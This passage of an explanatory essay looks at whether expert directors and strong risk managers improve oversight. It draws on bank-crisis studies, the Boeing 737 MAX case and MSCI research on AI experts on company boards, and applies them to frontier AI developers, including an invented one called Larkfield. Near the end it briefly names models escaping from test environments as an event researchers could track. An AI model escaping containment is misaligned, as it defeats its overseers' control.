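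Banking experience may have helped where general financial experience didn't, which would fit most of these results. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits the finding mentioned earlier that investors welcomed accountants on audit committees and were indifferent to other financial experts. If so, it would be another reason to list machine learning and AI safety as separate skills.

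### Strong risk managers

The evidence on banks' internal risk management is more encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) builds an index of how strong and independent risk managers were at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The index uses hand-collected information on how each company organised risk management.

In a 2012 version of the paper that covers 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli report that banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (the danger of very large losses) during it. The 2010 version compared each bank with itself over time, which ruled out the possibility that some banks had just always been more cautious. But it couldn't rule out the possibility that a bank strengthened its risk managers in the same year that it became more cautious for some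 other reason.

Minton and colleagues checked only whether a bank reported having a chief risk officer or a separate risk committee, and found no link between either one and how much the bank's share price moved. The two results are compatible because a bank can appoint a chief risk officer whom its traders ignore. That bank would count as having a chief risk officer in the simpler measure but should score low on an index of strength and independence.

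The index measures roughly what Boeing lacked, people whose job was to look for danger and who had enough influence to be heard. A company still needs expert directors, because somebody on the board has to understand what the risk managers report and support them when they disagree with the chief executive. But if a developer could have only one of the two, the bank studies would be a reason to choose a powerful head of safety over a director with a general background in AI.

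### Directors who share skills

Since 2009, American companies have had to explain publicly why they chose each director. In *Director skill sets*, Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018) used these explanations to list each director's skills and looked for skills that tend to appear together. Boards differed mainly in how diverse their directors' skills were, and companies performed better when the directors had more skills in common.

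This weakens the case for filling a board with one specialist for every risk. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2009) likewise found lower company value where directors differed more in their expertise and incentives. They point out that variety gives a board more information but makes it harder for directors to work together.

This could happen at Larkfield, the invented AI developer. If one director understands machine learning, another understands safety tests and a third understands security, each can only report conclusions to the other two. Nobody else can check the security expert's reasoning, so the board either defers to that person or ignores the advice. The two recruits Larkfield decided to look for would avoid some of this, because each would combine machine learning with one of the other skills. They could argue with each other about how a model works, and with an existing director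 about safety tests or security.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The data cover only the skills that companies chose to mention, and a stock phrase like the one Alphabet uses for most of its nominees can make a board look more uniform than it is. A company in a simple, profitable business may also need fewer kinds of director, so the type of business could explain both the overlap in directors' skills and the profits.

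Directors who think alike may also agree too easily. According to Zurn, Boeing's directors shared plenty of experience in finance and asked similar questions about the 737 MAX. Their overlap would have been more useful if two or three of them had also known something about aircraft. The finding supports having several directors who understand the main danger, but not a board whose members all have the same background.

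### Claims about AI expertise and returns

MIT researchers have reported that companies whose boards understand AI and other digital technology earn higher returns on equity than their industry peers. This is not evidence that such boards make AI safer, or even that they cause the higher returns. Successful technology companies can more easily recruit directors who know about AI, and they were often profitable before those directors arrived.

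Return on equity is also a poor measure of safety. It is profit divided by the shareholders' money, and in the table above the bank with the thinner cushion earned twice the return in a good year. An AI developer that cut its safety tests from two months to two weeks would probably raise its return on equity too, until something went wrong.

The MSCI Institute, a research body set up by the index company MSCI, has looked more closely at what AI experts do on boards. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, in *Enhancing AI Governance*, covered 1,120 large and medium-sized listed companies in developed countries. The share with at least one AI expert on the board rose from 15 per cent in December 2021 to 25 per cent in June 2025. But only 14 per cent had an expert whom the researchers considered "integrated", meaning that the director met all of five conditions:

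- **Expertise:** professional or academic experience in AI.
- **Independence:** no ties to management or to other special interests, such as a controlling shareholder.
- **Motivation:** at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or a company policy that directors should own some.
- **Bandwidth:** seats on fewer than four boards.
- **Empowerment:** a leadership role on the board, or a place on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

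Experts most often failed the last condition. A company that recruits a computer scientist but leaves that person off every important committee probably wanted the person's name more than their advice. The gap was widest in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, where 41 per cent of boards had an AI expert but only 11 per cent had an integrated one.

The paper overstates its case, though. It concludes that most boards that have added AI expertise have failed to integrate it, but if 25 per cent of boards have an expert and 14 per cent have an integrated one, more than half of the boards with experts have succeeded. The researchers also didn't test whether integration affects a company's decisions, its profits or the harm it does. They cite earlier research in which companies had less misconduct if their lead independent director met similar conditions. Misconduct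 is a closer measure of safety than share price, but that research covered one especially powerful director at each company, not experts in general.

Even the count of experts is uncertain. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 read directors' biographies, and it identified 286 of 14,528 directors, or 2 per cent, as AI experts. MSCI's analysts checked 254 biographies themselves and put the model's accuracy at 97 per cent. But if only 2 per cent of directors are experts, a model that answered "no" every time would be right about 98 per cent of the time, so we can't learn much from the check about how many experts GPT-5 missed or wrongly identified. The researchers also found no published biography for 3,028 of the directors and counted them all as non-experts.

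The definition of AI expertise doesn't include safety. Amazon had two integrated experts, presumably Andrew Ng and Daniel Huttenlocher, but so did Coca-Cola. Both companies may have chosen well, but their directors need to watch for very different things.

Of MSCI's conditions, the one on motivation suits AI safety least. MSCI writes for investors, so it reasonably wants directors whose wealth depends on the company's success. But that same loyalty to shareholders may have led financial experts to support risky banks. Anthropic's trustees, who are not allowed to own its shares, would fail this condition.

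In April 2026, the MSCI Institute showed the findings to a group of institutional investors. Several thought the minimum level of AI knowledge across the whole board might matter more than having one specialist, which fits the result on shared skills. They also suggested judging a board's oversight against how aggressively its company uses AI. By that standard, frontier developers would need stronger boards than almost any other company in the sample.

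### Rare disasters that fall on outsiders

None of these studies measured the harm that worries people most about frontier AI. Share prices could serve as a measure in the bank studies because a bank's bad loans eventually cost its shareholders money. If a model helps somebody attack a city's water supply, nearly all the damage falls on people who own no shares in the developer, so its share price might fall for a week and then recover.

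The Boeing case has the same limitation. Zurn wrote that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but the claim before her was the company's, and it concerned the billions of dollars that the crashes had cost Boeing and its investors. A similar suit over an AI disaster would be worth bringing only if the disaster cost the developer a lot of money. The oversight duty therefore gives directors less reason to prevent harm to other people when that harm would cost the company little.

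Severe AI disasters should also be rare, which makes it hard to learn from outcomes. Suppose six of twelve frontier developers put safety experts on their boards. Without experts, each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and experts cut that to 1 per cent. That would be a large benefit, but over ten years the expected number of disasters would be about 1.2 among the six developers without experts and 0.6 among the six with them. There is a 30 per cent chance that the six without experts would have no disaster in that time, and a 45 per cent chance that the six with experts would have at least one. Someone comparing the two groups could easily conclude that experts were useless or harmful.

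Researchers would do better to study events that happen more often, such as delayed releases, failed tests and models escaping from test environments. More reported events would not necessarily mean a developer was less safe, though. A developer with expert directors might report more escapes because someone on its board insisted on looking for them.

The explanations for what happened at the banks probably apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. The wider legal duties of directors at OpenAI and Anthropic should weaken the incentive to take risks when other people would bear the losses, though directors who own shares will still have that incentive. The duties don't address the complacency that can come with familiarity. Someone who has worked with language models for ten years has seen hundreds of strange results that turned out to be harmless, and may be too quick to assume that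 the next one is too.
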